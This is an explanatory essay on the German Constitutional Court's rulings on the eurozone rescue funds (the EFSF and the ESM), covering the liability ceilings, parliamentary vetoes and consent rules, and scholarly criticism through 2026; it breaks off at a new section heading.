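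The judges separately considered whether 190 billion euros was itself too much. Applying their lenient test of 2011, they accepted parliament's view that Germany could bear the sum on top of its commitments to Greece, the EFSF, the euro area's central banks and the IMF. They noted that economists disagreed sharply about the risks, but held that this did not make parliament's view evidently wrong.

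### Raising the ceiling

The limit can be raised. Under Article 10, the governors review the ESM's capital at least every five years and may increase it if they agree unanimously. The increase takes effect only after the members have completed their national procedures. In Germany, parliament must first pass a statute providing the additional capital.

Gauweiler argued that the Bundestag might not be free in practice to refuse an increase in the ESM's capital. If a state as large as Italy could no longer pay its debts, 700 billion euros might not be enough, and the treaty's purpose might then oblige Germany to agree to an increase. The Bundestag would still vote, but a refusal would put Germany in breach of international law.

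The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this reading in 2014, as Estonia's Supreme Court had done two years earlier. Under Article 10 the governors "may" increase the capital, and requiring unanimity and national procedures would make little sense if every member already had to agree. The judges also relied on the joint declaration, in which the members had reserved the right to decide for themselves whether to pay more. Germany can therefore lawfully refuse an increase even if the ESM needs one to survive, though refusing in the middle of a crisis would be politically difficult.

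### The German veto

A ceiling limits what Germany can lose, but it gives the Bundestag no say over how the ESM uses the money. In 2011 the judges had required that the Bundestag have a say over commitments of this size, and in the ESM that say depends on Germany's votes.

Members vote in proportion to their shares. The governors decide by mutual agreement on rescue loans and their conditions, on new types of aid and on the admission of new members, so Germany can block any of these. An emergency procedure allows urgent loans with 85% of the votes cast if the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that a delay would threaten the euro area. Most other decisions require 80%. Germany held 27.1464% of the votes, so the other members together had less than 73% and could reach neither threshold. They could outvote Germany only where a simple majority is enough, as with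 capital calls under Article 9(2) and the payment of dividends.

Under the treaty, Germany has this veto only because its share is large enough, and that share shrinks when new members join. If the share fell to 20%, the other members could take ordinary decisions without Germany, and at 15% they could also grant emergency loans. The judges considered the veto constitutionally necessary and found a way to preserve it. New members need unanimous approval, so the German government can make its consent depend on higher voting thresholds, and it must do so if the veto would otherwise disappear.

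The finance minister holds the veto as Germany's governor, so parliament also had to control how the minister votes. As under the EFSF rules of October 2011, the minister must vote against any proposal that the Bundestag has not approved. The minister may not stay away either, because mutual agreement requires unanimity only among those who vote, so an absent minister could not stop a loan.

The full chamber decides on rescue loans, their conditions and any change in the ESM's capital or lending limit. The budget committee handles matters such as capital calls under Article 9(1), though the chamber can take these over by a simple majority. Parliament has to pass a statute for a new type of aid.

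The instructions also have to reach the Board of Directors, which runs much of the ESM's business. The judges noted that each finance minister can freely appoint and recall a director, and so can tell the director how to vote. The government also said it would appoint a state secretary from the finance ministry. Gauweiler wanted the statute to guarantee that the director would answer to parliament, because a later government might appoint somebody else. The judges were satisfied that the statute already rests on the assumption that German representatives follow the Bundestag's decisions.

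### Secrecy and parliament

Several clauses of the treaty might have kept the Bundestag from learning what it was voting on. Article 32(5) makes the ESM's documents inviolable. Article 34 imposes professional secrecy on its governors, directors and staff, even after they leave, and Article 35(1) protects their official papers. Because the treaty mentions national parliaments in connection with the ESM's accounts, one could conclude that they have no right to other information.

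The judges thought the secrecy was mainly meant to keep information from outsiders such as financial traders. A parliament that has to approve a loan and answer to voters for it is not an outsider. It also needs the information because the European Parliament cannot supervise a fund outside the EU treaties. But other member states might see this differently, since some parliaments have fewer rights over such decisions or weaker rules for keeping secrets.

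The second condition for ratification therefore concerned information. The joint declaration met it by confirming that the three articles do not prevent ESM members from informing their parliaments comprehensively, as national rules provide. The German statute adds that Germany's representatives may not cite the ESM's professional secrecy to refuse a request from the Bundestag. A quarter of the budget committee's members, with the support of at least two parliamentary groups, can normally require the finance minister to report in person.

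### Losing the vote

The Bundestag would lose this control if Germany missed a payment. Under Article 4(8), a member that does not pay the full amount due loses all its votes until it has paid, and the ESM recalculates the majorities without it. The other members could then grant loans, set their conditions and call more capital, while the Bundestag would have no German vote to instruct. They still could not raise the ceiling, because a capital increase would require Germany to complete its national procedures.

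Germany would lose its votes even if it withheld payment because the ESM had asked for too much. The governors would rule on the dispute without Germany, which could then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Federal Constitutional Court assumed that Germany's votes would stay suspended throughout, so it held that Germany must pay first and dispute the amount afterwards. Germany can pay under reservation, offset the disputed sum against other claims or demand security.

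In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court had misgivings about Article 4(8) but accepted it, because Germany can always keep its votes by paying. Parliament therefore has a constitutional duty to ensure that Germany can pay every call in full and on time, up to its total subscription. The court left the question of whether parliament had done enough to its final judgment.

In 2014 the judges considered separately whether Germany would have the cash and whether the government would be allowed to spend it. The Bundestag's representatives said the Finance Agency, the state-owned company that manages the federal government's liquidity, could provide the cash in time. The judges accepted this as a factual assessment.

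The second question was harder. Parliament had authorised the finance ministry to give guarantees for the callable capital, but the judges held that this did not provide for the payments in the budget. The finance minister's emergency power does not reliably cover a call that parliament could foresee. A supplementary budget also takes precedence over that power, because it preserves parliament's right to decide. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat might pass such a budget within seven days if both cooperated and waived their deadlines, but nobody can count on that, particularly if different parties control the two chambers.

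Parliament therefore has to budget for an ESM capital call as soon as it can foresee one. The judges required a realistic forecast of a call's likelihood, timing and size. To assess the risk that a member will need help, parliament can look at the member's debts and when its bonds fall due. It must also consider the risks in the ESM's own borrowing and investments. The judges accepted a budget with no money for calls because parliament expected none. They did not grant the demand in one complaint that Germany keep the entire 190 billion euros in cash until the ESM calls it.

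This leaves a gap, because even a careful forecast can be wrong. If a large member stopped paying without warning, the managing director might call for money that the German budget did not contain, and the judges had just explained why neither remedy was certain to work within seven days. They still considered it virtually impossible that Germany would lose its votes. Presumably they relied on both chambers to act in time, since the Basic Law obliges everyone involved in the budget to make payment possible.

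### Why the missing exit clause did no harm

The ESM is a permanent fund, and its treaty contains no right to leave. The judges had insisted that the Bundestag must remain free to change course, but they thought the ceiling made an exit clause unnecessary. If a state's obligations can grow without its consent, leaving may be the only way to limit them. Germany's obligations under the treaty cannot exceed its subscription, so the Bundestag knew the worst case before it agreed, and any further commitment needs a new decision.

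The judges added in 2014 that members can leave the ESM even though its treaty has no explicit withdrawal clause. They did not say on what terms, or what would happen to the capital a departing member had already paid. They excused the missing clause mainly because of the ceiling, so they would probably have judged it more severely in a treaty with open-ended obligations.

### The fund in 2026

According to the ESM (2026), Germany's share fell slightly, to 26.5090%, when Bulgaria joined as the 21st member on 29 June 2026. Germany's subscription is now 189.4528 billion euros, of which it has paid in 21.65 billion, and the fund's total capital is 714.67 billion.

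Bulgaria's accession did not change the amount of Germany's subscription, which had already dropped by 572 million euros because of the rules for poorer members. These members subscribe less capital during their first 12 years in the euro. When such a reduction ends, the ESM recalculates the members' shares, as it did for 17 members after Estonia's reduction ended. The ESM's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026) shows the lower German figure in Annex II from January 2026. Because the declarations of 2012 refer to that annex, the ceiling has presumably fallen with the subscription.

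Germany's veto is not at risk, because new members would have to subscribe about 233 billion euros more before Germany's share fell to 20%. Bulgaria subscribed only 5.3 billion.

The clauses that the judges examined are still in force because a 2021 reform of the treaty has not taken effect. The reform would make the ESM a backstop for the Single Resolution Fund, which banks finance to help wind up failing banks. The ESM would lend to the fund if the fund ran out of money. Arnal (2026) points out in *Beyond the deadlock* that the fund is well capitalised at present but has no common public money behind it.

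All 21 members must ratify the reform, and only Italy has not. In March, Buti and Vignali (2026), in *Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can*, urged the country to ratify while markets were calm. Bonini (2026), in *ESM*, reported that by May the other members had stopped asking and were prepared to wait for Italy's general election in 2027. The unanimity requirement protects the Bundestag from an unwanted capital increase, but it also allows one country to hold up the reform.

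In June Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of the euro finance ministers, called this a missed opportunity for Europe but stressed that the ESM can continue its work under the existing treaty (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Mes*, 2026). On 9 November the ESM's managing director, Pierre Gramegna, again called for ratification, but the news agency Radiocor saw no sign that Italy intended to ratify.

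## The complainants' case that the limits are too weak

The people who sued over the rescue funds believed that parliament could keep its right to vote on every loan and still lose control of the money. They had little in common politically. Gauweiler belonged to the governing coalition. The professors who sued alongside him, including the constitutional lawyer Karl Albrecht Schachtschneider, compared the EU's use of its emergency powers in 2010 to a coup d'état. Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former Social Democratic justice minister, helped represent the thousands of citizens behind the largest complaint, and the Left party's group in the Bundestag brought its own case. According to the European University Institute's *Constitutional Change through Euro Crisis Law* (2019), some complainants also supported Alternative for Germany, a new party that narrowly failed to enter the Bundestag in 2013.

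### Why a free vote might not be free

Gauweiler argued that a parliament governs only if it can choose between alternatives. In May 2010 the government told the Bundestag that refusing the rescue would lead to catastrophe. He said a vote under such a threat was no real choice, especially since respected economists favoured having Greece's creditors accept losses instead. The Federal Constitutional Court also recorded his complaint that members voted on the EFSF with only a brief outline of the company's structure, without seeing its articles of association. Germany could veto an aid programme, but Gauweiler thought political pressure made the veto worth much less than it seemed.

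The size of the commitment makes this problem worse. Suppose Germany has already put 150 billion euros at risk, and a borrower needs another 20 billion to avoid default. The Bundestag can refuse, but Germany might then lose a large part of the 150 billion. Each loan therefore makes the next one harder to refuse, even if the Bundestag is legally free to do so.

The Court's answer concerned legal freedom. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court said its task was to keep the democratic process open, so that a new majority can change the law, and to prevent irreversible legal harm to future generations. The judges therefore gave great weight to the fact that Germany has no treaty duty to agree to a capital increase. They did not protect parliament against the possibility that refusing would be too expensive, and it is hard to see how they could have. Parliaments vote under economic pressure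 whenever a large domestic bank is about to fail, and a court that struck down such votes would have to decide for itself which alternatives were realistic.

Däubler-Gmelin's clients also objected that the ESM treaty had no exit clause. They argued that it created an automatic liability that later parliaments could not escape. International law lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions, and they doubted that leaving would free Germany from its existing obligations. The professors added that the fund would tie up German budgets indefinitely and force cuts in pensions and social benefits.

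The ceiling the judges relied on limits how much Germany can owe, but not for how long. A Bundestag elected in 2040 will still have to honour the callable capital that the Bundestag promised in 2012, unless Germany has left the fund by then.

### Defaults and losses

Members of the Left party thought it very likely that several states would fail to meet a capital call, leaving the solvent members to pay more. The 2012 declarations mostly resolved this concern, because they keep even these extra payments under the ceiling. But Germany may still have to pay more, up to the ceiling, if other states default.

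Gauweiler also feared losses from the ESM's own dealings. He expected the fund to lend for long periods with money borrowed for shorter ones. Suppose it lends 10 billion euros for twenty years at a fixed 2%, and raises the money by selling five-year bonds at 1%. At first it earns 100 million euros a year. If it then has to replace those bonds with new ones at 4%, it loses 200 million a year. The Bundestag can influence this borrowing only through guidelines. Gauweiler objected that these cannot rule out losses and that the Bundestag cannot make the ESM follow them. He called the government's forecast of no such losses a mere assertion.

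The judges still considered the guidelines sufficient. The ESM's pricing rules also reduce the danger, because the fund must aim to charge enough interest to cover its borrowing costs. This shifts part of the risk to the borrower, who may then find it harder to repay.

So far the government's forecast has held. The ESM has never called capital to cover a loss, even after interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, the kind of change Gauweiler had warned about. But its loans to Greece run until 2060, so the largest risk will remain for decades.

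### An upper limit without a number

If the ceiling itself is too high, the complainants can rely only on the limit that the Court connected with the principle of democracy. Under that limit, a commitment may not be so large that budget autonomy would fail for a considerable time. There are good reasons to think this gives them no real protection.

The Court has never put a figure on the limit or found that a commitment exceeded it. In 2014 it said it had still not had to decide whether democracy sets such a limit at all. In 2011 it had accepted commitments of about 170 billion euros. After parliament enlarged the EFSF guarantee and Germany joined the ESM, the maximum amounts for Greece and the two funds came to about 423 billion, more than the federal government spent in a year. Germany was never likely to lose the whole sum, but the Court accepted the larger total under the same test.

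Parliament also supplies most of the evidence for that test, because the judges defer to its forecasts. In the ESM case they also deferred to its view of what would happen if Germany acted differently. Suppose critics put the chance of losing 400 billion euros at 30%, while parliament puts it at 2%. To win, the critics have to show that parliament's figure is evidently wrong, not just less plausible than theirs, on a question about which economists disagree.

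Complainants also have to make their case early. By the time a payment has crippled the budget, the commitment is already binding and a judgment comes too late. Before that, the harm exists only in forecasts, and the Court leaves those to parliament.

The Left party's group had a more concrete objection. The Court had accepted that Germany could spread a large loss over many years by selling long-term bonds. The group replied that from 2016 the debt brake would bar the Bundestag from covering deficits by borrowing, so a large payment might leave it with no real budget choices for years or even decades. This is a serious point, but the debt brake allows a majority of the Bundestag's members to approve extra borrowing in an extraordinary emergency beyond the state's control, as they did in the pandemic. A wave of defaults in the euro area would probably qualify.

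The Court's best defence is that judges are badly placed to say how many billions a country can afford. They can check whether a treaty has a ceiling and whether a statute requires parliament's consent, and they forced changes on these points. The criticism therefore applies to the amount, since the Court is unlikely to stop a Bundestag majority from promising a very large but fixed sum.

### Who votes on what

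The Court thus relies heavily on parliament's consent, which makes it important who gives that consent and when. The ESM Financing Act, which the Federal Constitutional Court reproduced in its 2014 judgment, and the German act approving the ESM treaty divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision in the ESM | What the German government needs first |
|---|---|
| More capital from all members; a new type of aid | A federal statute |
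| Aid for a country in principle; the loan agreement and its conditions; a change in the ESM's lending limit | A vote of the full Bundestag |
| Important changes to a programme's conditions; further forms of aid within its agreed total; capital calls by the governors; guidelines for lending, borrowing and investing | The budget committee's consent |
| Payment of a single loan instalment | The budget committee's opinion, which the government must take into account but need not follow |
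| Bond purchases from investors, if even the discussion has to stay secret | The consent of a small special committee |

The full chamber can take over matters from the budget committee, but not a secret bond purchase from the special committee.

The complainants argued that the committee still decided too much. Gauweiler said that voters can judge their representatives only if they can follow the debate, as they can in the full chamber. The Bundestag answered that the committee only carries out what the chamber has already approved. It said that a capital call, for instance, collects a debt Germany has owed since it joined and doesn't create a new one. This answer is convincing for capital calls but less so for a programme's conditions, because the chamber may approve a loan on strict terms that the committee later allows the government to relax.

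The Left party's group also complained that the committee has no veto over calls to cover losses. A veto would have done little, since the ESM can make these calls against Germany's vote. For the group, this confirmed that parliament merely carries out decisions made elsewhere.

### Three days for Cyprus

The loan to Cyprus was the first ESM loan on which the complainants could test their case. The euro finance ministers settled the outline of a rescue on 25 March 2013, and the German finance ministry asked the Bundestag to approve it on Saturday 13 April. According to one group of complainants, members received the proposal, with 26 attachments, only three days before they voted on Thursday 18 April. This group asked for an injunction, which the Court refused on 17 April.

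The complainants argued that three days was too little time to check the estimates by the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF of how much Cyprus needed and whether it could repay its debts. They called the estimates contradictory and said the government had passed them on without checking them.

Gauweiler objected that the Bundestag voted on everything at once for Cyprus, after the negotiations had ended. Under the ESM treaty, the governors first decide whether to help a country at all, and only then does the Commission negotiate the conditions. He argued that the Bundestag should therefore vote twice. By the time it voted on Cyprus, a refusal would have wrecked a finished agreement among governments, so he thought members could no longer freely decide whether Cyprus should get help.

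Gauweiler also doubted that Cyprus qualified for an ESM loan. The ESM may lend only if this is indispensable for the financial stability of the euro area as a whole, and Cyprus had one of the area's smallest economies. The Commission, after consulting the European Central Bank, argued that a Cypriot insolvency could again cast doubt on the integrity of the euro area. Gauweiler replied that the insolvency of any member might frighten investors, so by this reasoning the condition would exclude no one. He wanted the Court to require verifiable data on how closely the country's financial system was connected with the others.

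The Court set out these complaints in its 2014 judgment but did not rule separately on the Cyprus vote. Its general answer was that the Bundestag influences the risk of later losses by voting on each loan. That answer depends on members having time to understand the details of what they are approving. The outline of the rescue had been public for more than three weeks, so members could form a view on the principle, but they had much less time to study the details.

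### The votes on Greece

The Bundestag also had little time to make most of its decisions on Greece. The table shows the main votes, with Cyprus for comparison. The second column gives the date when the euro governments or their finance ministers reached the underlying agreement.

| Subject | Agreement | Bundestag vote | Days between | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loans to Greece | 2 May 2010 | 7 May 2010 | 5 | 390 | 72 | 139 |
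| EFSF | 9 May 2010 | 21 May 2010 | 12 | 319 | 73 | 195 |
| Second Greek programme | 21 February 2012 | 27 February 2012 | 6 | 496 | 90 | 5 |
| Easier terms for Greece | 27 November 2012 | 30 November 2012 | 3 | 473 | 100 | 11 |
| Cyprus | 25 March 2013 | 18 April 2013 | 24 | 487 | 102 | 13 |
| Talks on a third Greek programme | 13 July 2015 | 17 July 2015 | 4 | 439 | 119 | 40 |
| Third Greek programme | 14 August 2015 | 19 August 2015 | 5 | over 450 | 113 | 18 |

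The Bundestag never refused a rescue that the government put to it. Some members voted against them, including sixty from Merkel's own parliamentary group in July 2015, but she could count on votes from other parties.

The third Greek programme followed the two steps that Gauweiler had found missing in the Cyprus case. The Bundestag voted in July on whether to open talks and in August on the result. In July it could have stopped the programme before anyone had negotiated the terms, but this would have taken unusual courage four days after a summit that had nearly ended in Greece's departure from the euro.

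The Bundestag's unbroken series of approvals does not prove that it had no influence. A government that knows its own members of parliament will reject a soft deal may never agree to one. The Bundestag would then approve everything because the government had already taken its views into account. One has to look at what happened before the votes to tell whether parliament had this kind of influence or was a rubber stamp.

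### Did the votes change the bargaining?

Wimmel (2014), in *Die Mitwirkungsrechte des Bundestages in der Euro-Krise*, examined whether the Bundestag's new rights gave it more power over the government. In a parliamentary system, the governing parties usually hold the majority in the chamber and have little reason to use a veto against their own ministers. Wimmel concluded that power did not shift where a simple majority was enough, but that it did in June 2012, when the ESM treaty and a parallel treaty on budget discipline needed two-thirds of the votes, which gave the opposition a veto.

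This argument relies on how parliamentary systems normally work, so it may underrate the chance of a rebellion within the governing parties. Still, it supports the Left's members, who had demanded a two-thirds majority for particularly serious ESM decisions, such as a capital increase. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this part of their complaint as inadmissible and saw no sign that larger commitments require larger majorities. If Wimmel is right, the judges turned down the one rule that would have made parliament's votes a stronger check on a government with a stable majority.

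Moschella (2017), in *When Some Are More Equal than Others*, compared the negotiations on the three Greek programmes, using financial press reports and interviews with senior officials who had helped draft the terms. The first two programmes came from temporary arrangements. The third came from the ESM, under which the Bundestag had to approve both the opening of talks and their outcome. No other parliament in the euro area voted at both stages. Austria's, for example, voted only before the talks, and Estonia's only afterwards.

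If parliamentary votes matter, governments that face them should bargain harder and find it harder to compromise. Moschella found that under the ESM the creditors' positions did harden, and they disagreed more among themselves. She thought a German preference for austerity could not by itself explain the harder line of 2015, because in 2012 the German government had agreed to new aid and a temporary relaxation of the budget targets, even though the first Greek programme had gone off course. As a further check, she compared Germany with governments that took a similar line but whose parliaments had less power, such as Finland's.

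The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from three rounds of talks with one country, and by 2015 other things had changed besides the voting rules. Greece had elected a government that promised to end austerity, and its voters had rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. Creditors might have hardened their positions even without a vote in Berlin. Moschella also studied how governments bargained, so her results do not show that the Bundestag obtained a different interest rate, a smaller loan or stricter conditions.

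They do count against the bleakest version of the complainants' case, in which the Bundestag only approves what others have written. Calliess (2013), a law professor who represented the Bundestag in the ESM case, likewise argued that its role in European policy could no longer be called empty. If Moschella is right, the Bundestag's influence came largely from what the German government expected members of parliament to accept, and the other euro governments had to take account of a parliament that their own voters had not elected when they negotiated.

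## The critics' case that the Court went too far

Many German constitutional lawyers doubt that judges should decide when a parliament has given up too much control over its budget, especially at the request of any voter who dislikes the result.

### Every voter a possible claimant

The complainants of 2010 could vote, and their votes counted equally. They objected that the parliament they had helped to elect approved guarantees they thought ruinous. The normal remedy for that is the next election. If voters can instead take the majority to court, the right to vote becomes a right to challenge the majority's decisions, and anyone whose side lost in parliament can argue the case again before eight judges.

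Wendel (2013), in *Judicial Restraint and the Return to Openness*, objects that the Court's approach lets virtually every German voter start a general constitutional review of a European treaty. More than 37,000 people did so in 2012 over the ESM and the parallel treaty on budget discipline, a record for the Court.

Tomuschat and Bryde had already objected to the Maastricht judgment on these grounds in 1993. Christoph Schönberger and Martin Nettesheim made similar criticisms after the Lisbon judgment of 2009, and the judges cited all four in 2011. *The Ruling of the German Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (Tomuschat, 2009) described the citizen's right to a powerful legislature as a theory the Court had established for itself. *Lisbon in Karlsruhe* (Schönberger, 2009) noted that Germany approves changes to the EU treaties by the same two-thirds majorities as constitutional amendments.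 A single citizen can therefore ask the Court to block a treaty change approved by a majority large enough to amend the constitution. If the judges then rely on the eternity clause, no majority can overrule them.

The Bundestag sided with the critics in 2011. It told the judges that the complainants were acting as champions of the public, although the guarantees affected them only indirectly.

In reply, the Federal Constitutional Court stressed that the right was narrow, and it based the citizen's claim to democracy on human dignity. It added that a parliament can give up too much of its power well before anything like a totalitarian takeover.

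Letting voters sue also has a practical justification, because a majority that gives power away will not take itself to court and the minority may be too small to act. Only 73 members voted against the EFSF act, fewer than half of the about 155 needed to ask the Court to review a statute. But a parliamentary group could have sued on its own, as the Left's did over the ESM two years later, so voters' suits were not strictly necessary to bring the issue before the Court.

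One of the eight judges voted against admitting the complaints. The judgment includes neither the judge's name nor the reasons for the vote, so it is unclear whether the judge rejected the whole theory or only its extension from transfers of power to guarantees. The majority made admission fairly easy because nobody had yet settled when a guarantee violates the right to vote. The complainants only had to argue plausibly that the two acts were first steps towards an automatic and growing liability.

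The voters' right has since grown. In September 2012 the judges placed the core of parliament's right to information under the eternity clause. Wendel concludes that a voter can now apparently complain that the Bundestag failed to secure its own access to information. The voter could challenge only the general arrangements, not the withholding of a single document. Still, Wendel thinks the example shows how hard it has become to define the limits of the right.

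This dispute is purely legal. Whether voters had a right to sue does not depend on how much control the Bundestag actually had over spending after 2011.

### Calliess's trap

Five days after the 2011 ruling, Calliess (2011), in *Die Stabilität des Euro in der Falle?*, broadly welcomed it but pointed to two passages that seemed to contradict each other. In one, the judges said that Germany had joined the currency union only as a "stability community", with sound public finances in every member state. In the other, they treated the Bundestag's budget power as part of the constitution's unamendable core and said that the EU may not take over tax decisions to any considerable extent. Calliess thought the crisis had shown that the euro could stay stable only if the EU gained real control over national budgets, so the Basic Law would require a stable currency but forbid the EU control needed to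 achieve it.

If the European Commission could reject any national budget with a deficit above 3% of GDP, it might have stopped Greece's deficit from reaching almost 13%. But it could also send back a budget that the Bundestag had adopted, and on a strict reading of the ruling, Germany could agree to that only under a new constitution. Calliess did not want one and thought most citizens did not either. Voßkuhle, the Court's president, added to the worry later that month when he told a newspaper that the Basic Law's room for further integration was probably largely exhausted.

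How much the rulings constrain politicians depends partly on which parts of a judgment are binding. The Court holds that both the outcome and its main reasons are. Some scholars think only the outcome is, and in 2011 the outcome was only that the complaints failed.

Calliess proposed separating the core of the budget power from the rest. The Basic Law commits Germany to European integration as well as to democracy, so he wanted the judges to decide case by case what the eternity clause protects. A treaty that took some budget decisions away from the Bundestag could then be lawful.

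In its 2012 judgment, the Court moved some way towards Wendel's position. In passages he quotes, the judges said that the eternity clause does not freeze existing law and protects only the structures and procedures that keep the democratic process open. If the currency union cannot work as originally designed, the legislature has to decide how to change it. In 2011 the judges had called the independence of national budgets constitutive for the union. They now described the treaty amendment permitting the ESM as a fundamental redesign that moved away from that independence, but still allowed it. Wendel suspects that they could not agree on a single line of argument, but he welcomes the result as a return to openness.

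The same judgment showed how Germany can accept stricter budget rules. In the parallel treaty, 25 EU states had promised to keep their budgets close to balance. The judges approved it because most of its rules matched the debt brake or existing EU obligations and it did not let EU bodies intervene directly in national budget laws. In the 2011 case, the Bundesbank had similarly recommended to the Court that the European limits be anchored more firmly in national law, as Germany had done with its debt brake.

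The dilemma is less severe than it looked in September 2011. A state may bind itself and let others supervise it, and on Calliess's reading it might go further. Nobody has yet tested a power for the EU to reject a national budget, which would be the hard case. The dilemma depends on economics as well as on the legal question of what the eternity clause protects. It exists only if national rules and outside supervision are too weak to keep a currency union stable.

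### The voters of debtor states

The Court did not want German voters to pay for the decisions of governments they cannot remove. Greek voters could make the same complaint about the Bundestag, since they had no vote in German elections but their taxes and pensions depended on terms that a German majority was willing to approve. A veto that protects self-government in Germany may therefore reduce it in the country that needs the money.

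Wendel also criticises the theory behind the rulings, arguing that the Court ties democracy to the nation state and overlooks other sources of legitimacy in a union whose people are citizens of both a state and the EU. On this view, asking only whether the Bundestag remains in control leaves out most of the people a rescue affects.

A 2024 ruling on European elections offers a way to test the argument. The Court accepted an EU rule that requires Germany to exclude parties with less than 2% of the vote from the European Parliament. It endorsed the idea that each member state should design its electoral law so that it could serve as a model for the whole Union. Knecht (2025), in *Breaking with Lisbon*, suggests that if this idea is applied more generally, national decisions that affect the whole EU should be judged with the whole EU in mind.

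The test gives a mixed result when applied to rescue loans. Every parliament can reasonably claim the right to approve its own country's spending, so the principle generalises easily. But if twenty parliaments each had an independent 95% chance of approving a loan, all twenty would approve it only about 36% of the time. Real parliaments' votes are not independent, because their governments have usually agreed on the loan and command majorities at home. Still, requiring parliamentary approval in every country could make rescues unreliable, even if requiring it in one country is harmless.

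The Court's defenders can reply that no state has a right to another's money. A lender may set conditions, the parliament responsible for the money may vote on them, and the borrower may refuse. In a crisis, refusing can mean insolvency, so the borrower is about as free as the Bundestag was in May 2010, when the government warned of catastrophe. The judges thought legal freedom was enough for the Bundestag. Anyone who agrees has little reason to demand more for the Greek parliament, while anyone convinced by Gauweiler's complaint should probably accept the Greek one too.

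The German veto comes from the ESM treaty, which requires mutual agreement on loans, not from the Court. Without the rulings, the finance minister would have held the veto and used it with less supervision. The judges gave the Bundestag control of it and forbade Germany to give it up, so the other states cannot negotiate its removal.

How much the Bundestag's votes affected debtor states is an empirical question, and Moschella's evidence that creditors took a harder line does not show that Greece got worse terms. If the votes had little effect, most of this criticism fails, and so does much of the defenders' claim that the rulings gave parliament real power.

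### Judges and financial risk

The Court does not claim that it can forecast a sovereign default. Wendel counted six places in the 2012 judgment where the Court deferred to the legislature's assessment. By then it deferred even on the basic choices about how the currency union should develop. Wendel defends this deference on democratic grounds. He argues that the Court could give a final answer to such economic questions but would lack the legitimacy to do so.

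The remaining disagreement is about whether the judges should have been involved at all, given how little they were willing to review. The ESM could not start without Germany, so their involvement made the whole currency union wait for a court in Karlsruhe. The judges were also under pressure at home, where 54% of German voters in one poll wanted them to stop the ratification temporarily.

The judges limited the damage by changing their usual method. When someone asks for an injunction and the outcome of the main case is open, the Court normally compares only the harm from granting it wrongly with the harm from refusing it wrongly. Either mistake could have been very serious here. If the Court wrongly refused the injunction, Germany might have bound itself to an unconstitutional treaty that it could not easily leave. If it wrongly granted one, it might have blocked a lawful rescue fund for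 a long time in the middle of a crisis. The judges therefore examined the merits in summary form straight away, as the federal government had suggested.

Wendel also considers the two conditions of 2012 highly questionable. The judges had listed many good reasons why Germany could not owe more than its share, and he thinks Article 8(5) could hardly have been clearer. This criticism seems too harsh, because the declarations took fifteen days and removed a doubt that could have cost Germany tens of billions of euros if other members had defaulted.

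He has a stronger point about how Germany could leave the treaty if the declarations fail. The members called their shared reading an essential basis of their consent, apparently so that a state could leave under the international rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. It is doubtful whether a new interpretation of an unchanged treaty counts as such a change. The judges had insisted that Germany must not be bound if its reservation proved ineffective, and the declarations may not fully ensure that.

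The two sides largely agree that judges are poor at assessing financial risk. They disagree about whether the constitution sets a limit on the size of commitments, one that judges would enforce only in an extreme case.

### Parliament against its own government

The main defence of the rulings is that the Bundestag needed protection from the German government more than from Brussels. Recker read the 2011 judgment this way, as a decision to protect parliament's budget power. The judgment gave the budget committee a right of consent to most EFSF guarantees. In June 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that ministers could not wait until later to inform parliament about the ESM.

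Three months later, the judges extended the protection to the core of parliament's right to information, which Wendel points out they had never before placed under the eternity clause. In June they had left open how much the government must tell the Bundestag while it negotiates treaties unconnected with the EU. Wendel argues that the new right cannot be limited to EU cases, because it follows from democracy in general. If so, the Bundestag must be able to obtain what it needs to judge the essential basis and consequences of a decision, whatever kind of treaty is involved.

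These gains are real, but not all of them support letting voters sue. The Greens' parliamentary group won the case on information, and two members of the Bundestag won the case against the panel of nine. Suits by voters led to the committee's right of consent in 2011 and, together with a suit by the Left's group, to the declarations of 2012. One can therefore believe that the Court was right to strengthen parliament but should have waited for members of parliament to sue.

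Wendel also observes that the judges kept a role for themselves, because each parliamentary approval the Court requires gives those entitled to challenge it a new opportunity to do so in Karlsruhe. Parliament may gain power over the finance minister but still have to satisfy the Court repeatedly.

Whether the new rights gave the Bundestag more power in practice is again a factual matter, on which Wimmel was more sceptical than Moschella.

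### The doctrine since 2020

Legal scholars writing in 2025 mostly agree that the Court has kept its tests but applied them less strictly. In Knecht's account, the Court was strictest in May 2020, when the judges replaced the EU court's assessment with their own and held that a European Central Bank bond-buying programme exceeded the EU's powers. In December 2022 they allowed the EU's pandemic borrowing. Peter Müller, the only judge to dissent, thought his colleagues were retreating from the review of EU powers.

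The 2024 election ruling went further in tone. The judges had long used "responsibility for integration" to mean parliament's duty to keep the EU within constitutional limits, but now they derived from it a duty to help the European Parliament function. Knecht links the change partly to new judges. Voßkuhle, the last member of the Lisbon bench, left in 2020. Müller and Peter Huber have since left too, and many regarded Huber as the main architect of the Court's critical line on the EU. Knecht also warns that the complaint was bound to fail, so the judges may simply have been polite about it.

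A second sign came in October 2025 with the Egenberger decision on a church employer's hiring rules. Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025) presents it as part of a consistent realignment in favour of EU law.

Despite all this, voters can still bring complaints to the Court. In 2022 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints about pandemic borrowing as unfounded, so it had admitted them and examined their substance. It dismissed the 2024 complaint as inadmissible because the complainants had not shown that the 2% rule could possibly violate the constitution's core. Knecht cites Lukas Märtin and Ruth Weber, who in 2025, more than thirty years after Tomuschat and Bryde, were still criticising the procedure for having lost its boundaries.

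The budget rules also continue to constrain Germany to some extent. Weber (2025), in *Understanding the EU's Self-conception Through its Financial Integration*, argues that under the Court's case law Germany could not agree to a tax levied by the EU itself unless the member states had capped the revenue. Others think the limits have already been loosened too much. Meyer and Lucke (2026), in *Ukraine-Darlehen*, describe the EU's loan to Ukraine as, in effect, collective borrowing by the member states.

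## Whether joint EU borrowing fits under the limits

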